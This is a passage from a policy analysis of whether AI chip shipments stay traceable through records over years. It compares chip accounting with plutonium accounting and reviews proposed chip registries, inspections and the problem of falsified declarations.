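The first three losses recur every year. Among the other buyers, the share still traceable after one year is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 86 percent. Compounded over five years, it falls to about 46 percent. The last loss happens once, just after the minimum period the law usually requires for keeping export papers ends.

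| Years since shipment | Traceable, large companies | Traceable, other buyers | Share of all 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68,600 | 25,700 | 94% |
| 3 | 65,900 | 18,800 | 85% |
| 5 | 63,300 | 13,800 | 77% |
| 10 | 28,600 | 3,200 | 32% |

Removing one assumption at a time shows which of them drives the result:

| Assumption removed | Traceable after 5 years | Traceable after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
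| None | 77,000 | 32,000 |
| Resale without a record | 90,000 | 41,000 |
| Company closures | 79,000 | 33,000 |
| Scrapping without a record | 82,000 | 36,000 |
| Discarding files after five years | 77,000 | 64,000 |

For the first five years, undocumented resale degrades the reconstruction most. By year ten, the loss of discarded files matters more than the other three causes combined. An investigator could still trace 64,000 chips if companies kept all their files, but only about 6,000 if they threw out 90 percent of them. Only the companies know which case is closer to their practice.

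The five-year figure also depends on the split between buyers. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's disclosures that its top four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. If large companies bought only half of the 100,000 chips, the five-year figure would drop from 77 to 68 percent.

Constant yearly rates are also too smooth, because a cloud company is likely to retire a whole generation of chips at about the same time, possibly just as the original sales files expire. If the large companies sold a quarter of their remaining chips in year six without usable records, the ten-year figure would fall from 32 to 25 percent.

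The illustration is too pessimistic in one respect. A company that still runs a chip can find it in its own data centre, even if the invoice is lost. An investigator who could enter the building would find many of the chips that could not be traced through documents alone.

### How long the chips last

Chip failure rates affect how much the lost evidence matters, because no one needs a record of who owns a chip that no longer works. Published estimates of these rates vary widely.

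*Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), gives a useful life of one to three years and cites an unnamed Google architect who blamed heat and electrical stress. An AFP story carried by Channels TV (2025) reports that a Meta study found a failure rate of 9 percent a year, and that critics expect chips to last two or three years. Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six years. The answer affects company accounts, and the investor Michael Burry estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, Fortune (2025) reports.

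Some of the alarming figures count interruptions to computing jobs rather than dead chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on up to 16,384 H100 chips. Treating each one as a dead chip would give a failure rate of about 17 percent a year. But restarting the job on the same hardware resolved 23 percent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of 256 chips, according to production reports cited in *Leto* (2026).

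*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) allows a better estimate. It reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a job with about 32,000 chips. Faults in the chips' main memory caused 22.9 percent of the interruptions, and faulty processors caused another 7.4 percent. With eight chips to a server, these two kinds of fault add up to about 3 per 100 chips a year, though some of those chips probably worked again after a reset. The American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier replaced only 0.45 percent of its chips a year.

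Operators' experience also points to the lower rates. The software engineer Goedecke collects several examples. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, and Google has reported eight-year-old chips in full use. These are the companies' own statements, but they are hard to reconcile with a maximum life of three years.

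If nobody scrapped any of the 100,000 chips, 74,000 would still work after ten years at an annual failure rate of 3 percent, and 39,000 would at 9 percent. Wear alone would therefore leave many of the missing chips working after a decade, by which time most of their records could be gone.

Owners may stop using working chips for economic reasons. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* notes that each new generation does more computing per watt. Where power is scarce, an old chip can become uneconomical to run, and its resale value then approaches zero. Epoch AI examined five chip designs since Nvidia's V100 and found a median of 3.9 years (range 2.3 to 4.5) between a design's release and the publication of the last leading model trained on it.

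That figure describes what leading developers chose to use when they could buy something better. A government with a secret project might have no better chips available, and would not need its chips to earn more than their electricity costs. Falling resale prices could even help it, because it could buy old chips cheaply, often from small firms that keep poor records.

### Whether missing chips stop mattering

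The world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast that any one shipment soon becomes a tiny part of it. The stock had passed the computing power of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

The next table compares the untraceable chips from the illustration, counted as one H100 each, with a world total that starts at 15 million. It includes a slower growth rate because 2.6-fold annual growth for ten years would multiply the total by about 14,000, which is hard to believe.

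| Years since shipment | Untraceable chips | Part of world total, growing 2.6-fold a year | Part of world total, growing 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,700 | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 3 | 15,300 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 5 | 22,900 | 1 in 78,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 | 68,200 | 1 in 3.1 million | 1 in 13,000 |

The missing chips lose importance much faster than the evidence disappears if growth is fast, but if growth is slow, their share rises for about two years and then falls.

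However, this is reassuring only for a single year's shipment. Later shipments are larger, and owners lose track of some of those chips too. If the stock grew 2.6-fold a year and every shipment lost its records as in the illustration, about 6 to 9 percent of the world's AI computing power would be untraceable from documents at any time. In a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, that is roughly one million. Most of them would be less than three years old.

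A further objection is that better algorithms let old chips do more. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Part of that fall comes from newer chips, which would not help someone using old ones, but better software would help them.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, answer that the same advances usually also make large training runs more efficient, so those with the most computing power stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. On this view, an agreement needs to oversee the most advanced systems at any given time, and a shrinking share of the total is the right measure.

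The answer is weaker if the agreement sets a fixed limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 computing operations. By its figures, 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in about 12 days, and the 15,300 chips missing after three years could reach it in 18 hours if someone connected them all. The number of chips in the rest of the world doesn't affect that calculation. Assuming algorithms also improved threefold a year, 1,000 chips would after three years do the work that once took 27,000.

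Such an agreement might also slow the production of new chips. The world total would then stop growing, and the missing chips would remain the same share of it until they broke down. Growth would therefore be least likely to make old chips irrelevant when a government most wanted a full account of them.

### Chips and plutonium compared

Missing chips would become unusable much sooner than missing plutonium. At a failure rate of 3 percent a year, half of the chips would have failed after 23 years, while a hidden stock of plutonium-239 loses 0.3 percent in a century. A state that hid 4 kilograms of plutonium in 1970 would still have enough for a weapon, although much of the evidence of its production may be gone. Hidden plutonium can also become more important over time, because a few hidden weapons matter more when other states have disarmed.

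*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares how inspectors could verify nuclear and AI treaties. The table adds points from the nuclear cases described earlier.

| Feature | AI chips | Plutonium and HEU | Which is easier to account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of account | Separate items with serial numbers | Bulk material, measured with some error | Chips |
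| Makers | A few companies | State plants in about ten countries | Chips |
| Records | Commercial and scattered, often with a five-year minimum | Secret, but some survive from the 1940s | Depends on the age |
| Traces of production | None that show a total | Isotopes in graphite, tails and waste | Plutonium and HEU |
| Changes of owner | Common, often across borders | Rare, mostly within one state | Plutonium and HEU |
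| Amount that matters | Perhaps a thousand chips | A few kilograms | Chips |
| Useful life | Years, perhaps a decade or two | Thousands of years or more | Chips |

A reconstruction of chip shipments has the advantage that chips can be counted. Two teams counting the same 10,000 chips should get the same number, but their measurements of the same tank of nuclear waste may differ by enough plutonium for several weapons. It also helps that the chip industry is concentrated, while uranium sources and nuclear facilities are, as Baker notes, relatively spread out.

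The most serious disadvantage in reconstructing chip shipments is the lack of physical traces. Baker notes that centrifuge plants scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and finds no obvious equivalent for AI. Measuring a reactor's graphite can partly make up for lost logbooks, but no laboratory measurement can replace a reseller's lost files. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium while the records survive, and probably harder once they are lost, unless inspectors can find the chips themselves.

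### Proposals for a baseline

Several groups have proposed setting a starting point for chips, for the same reasons that favour an early nuclear declaration. They make different assumptions about which records survive.

Aarne and Petrie write mainly about the "flexHEG", a security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and prove how the chip had been used. Many existing chips would lack one, so Aarne and Petrie propose a one-time census based on chip makers' records and any government registries. Inspectors would then visit randomly selected sites to check that each chip was still with its registered owner.

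Aarne and Petrie expect the census to reach very high coverage "relatively easily", though they accept that perfect coverage would be very difficult. They argue that a few multinational companies hold most chips and that export rules already require those companies to keep records. The first point fits the illustration, in which paper records alone are enough to trace 90 percent of the large companies' chips after five years. The second point is weaker because Avellar and Grunewald found that the general American record-keeping rule does not cover inventory logs.

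Without those records, outsiders can make only partial estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a "significant minority" of computing power to unnamed "Other" customers and leaves out smuggled chips. It generally counts a chip when the maker delivers it to the immediate customer, which may be a company that only assembles servers. Searches for the buildings that house the chips have been more successful. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) captured only 10 to 20 percent of AI supercomputer capacity from public sources, but by September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites. The two figures measure slightly different things, and neither project lists individual chips.

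The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute relies more directly on old sales records. Authorities would collect those "covering the previous few years" from chip makers, distributors and server builders, and compare them with what owners declare. Within 120 days, each government would submit a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, listing serial numbers "where available". It would update the register at least every 90 days.

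The authors expect authorities to find the largest clusters first:

| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | Target for registering them |
|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 |
| Over 100 | Day 100 |
| Over 16 | Year 2 |

"The previous few years" is a sensible limit because it falls within the usual five-year retention period. In the illustration, three-year-old papers would still be enough to trace 85 percent of a shipment. The schedule is less convincing for small clusters. Scher and colleagues themselves rate sales records as very useful to domestic authorities for clusters of 1,000 or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer. By year two, some of the oldest files would also be more than five years old, so authorities would need to order companies on the first day to keep everything.

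The draft would also prevent new gaps. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before anyone moved AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so once the agreement took effect, an owner could no longer explain a missing chip by claiming to have shredded it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes that makers register every powerful AI chip when they produce it, and that a central registry then record each change of owner and location. Because registration would begin at production, the plan needs no old records for new chips, but it would do little about chips that buyers already have.

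*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the common logic, which is to locate the chips once and then keep them under watch. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. They would need access to the building but no special hardware. The paper includes tracking existing chips among the measures that governments need to begin early.

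### Cost, secrecy and false entries

A registry would be cheap compared with the chips in it, and Aarne and Petrie expect managing one to cost little. Inspections would cost more, but Baker roughly estimates that their cost would be near or below what states already accept for nuclear inspections. That estimate covers only AI development in data centres and excludes consumer chips, which would be far more numerous and scattered.

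Companies would object that sales files reveal their customers and strategy. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors could check samples of the data rather than all of it. A company could also commit to its full list with a hash, as has been proposed for nuclear declarations. Governments have shared more sensitive information than this. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But they did so because they feared nuclear war, and Baker judged in 2023 that AI security was still a relatively low priority.

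Privacy is easier to protect because few private individuals own large clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the draft agreement's threshold would exempt nearly all hobbyists, and Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer chips altogether. But someone could spread 1,000 chips over 63 sites without reaching the threshold at any of them. The draft forbids this if the aim is to evade monitoring, but inspectors would still have to discover it.

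False entries are a harder problem. Prosecutors in the smuggling case involving men connected with Super Micro allege that the men set up non-working replica servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A census based only on labels would have counted the replicas as genuine. Inspectors could switch servers on, or use what Avellar and Grunewald call random return requests, which require an owner to send back chosen chips at short notice. A replica would fail a return request, but an owner given too much notice could borrow a genuine chip.

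Aarne and Petrie also warn that governments could press domestic companies to falsify records. This would be harder with imported chips, since the foreign maker, the server builder and the customs service would each have their own record of the sale. Those records provide an independent check only while they survive, so after five or ten years there might be few left to contradict a false register.

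A state that makes its own chips, most notably China, could control almost all of the evidence. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 report, Huawei runs a data centre in Inner Mongolia on its own Ascend chips, with an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. If China stayed outside a registry, foreign chipmakers could still list their sales there, but not Huawei's production or smuggled chips. Outsiders would have to estimate Chinese production from satellite images, intelligence and purchases of chip-making equipment, much as they now estimate Russian HEU.

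Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar gap. Baker recounts that the negotiators of the original inspection system left the detection of secret facilities largely to national intelligence agencies, partly because they expected those agencies to find and report them. The agencies did not do so in Iraq. A chip registry that covered only declared owners would also rely on intelligence agencies to find undeclared chips, and a government's hidden data centre would leave even less physical residue than a secret nuclear facility.
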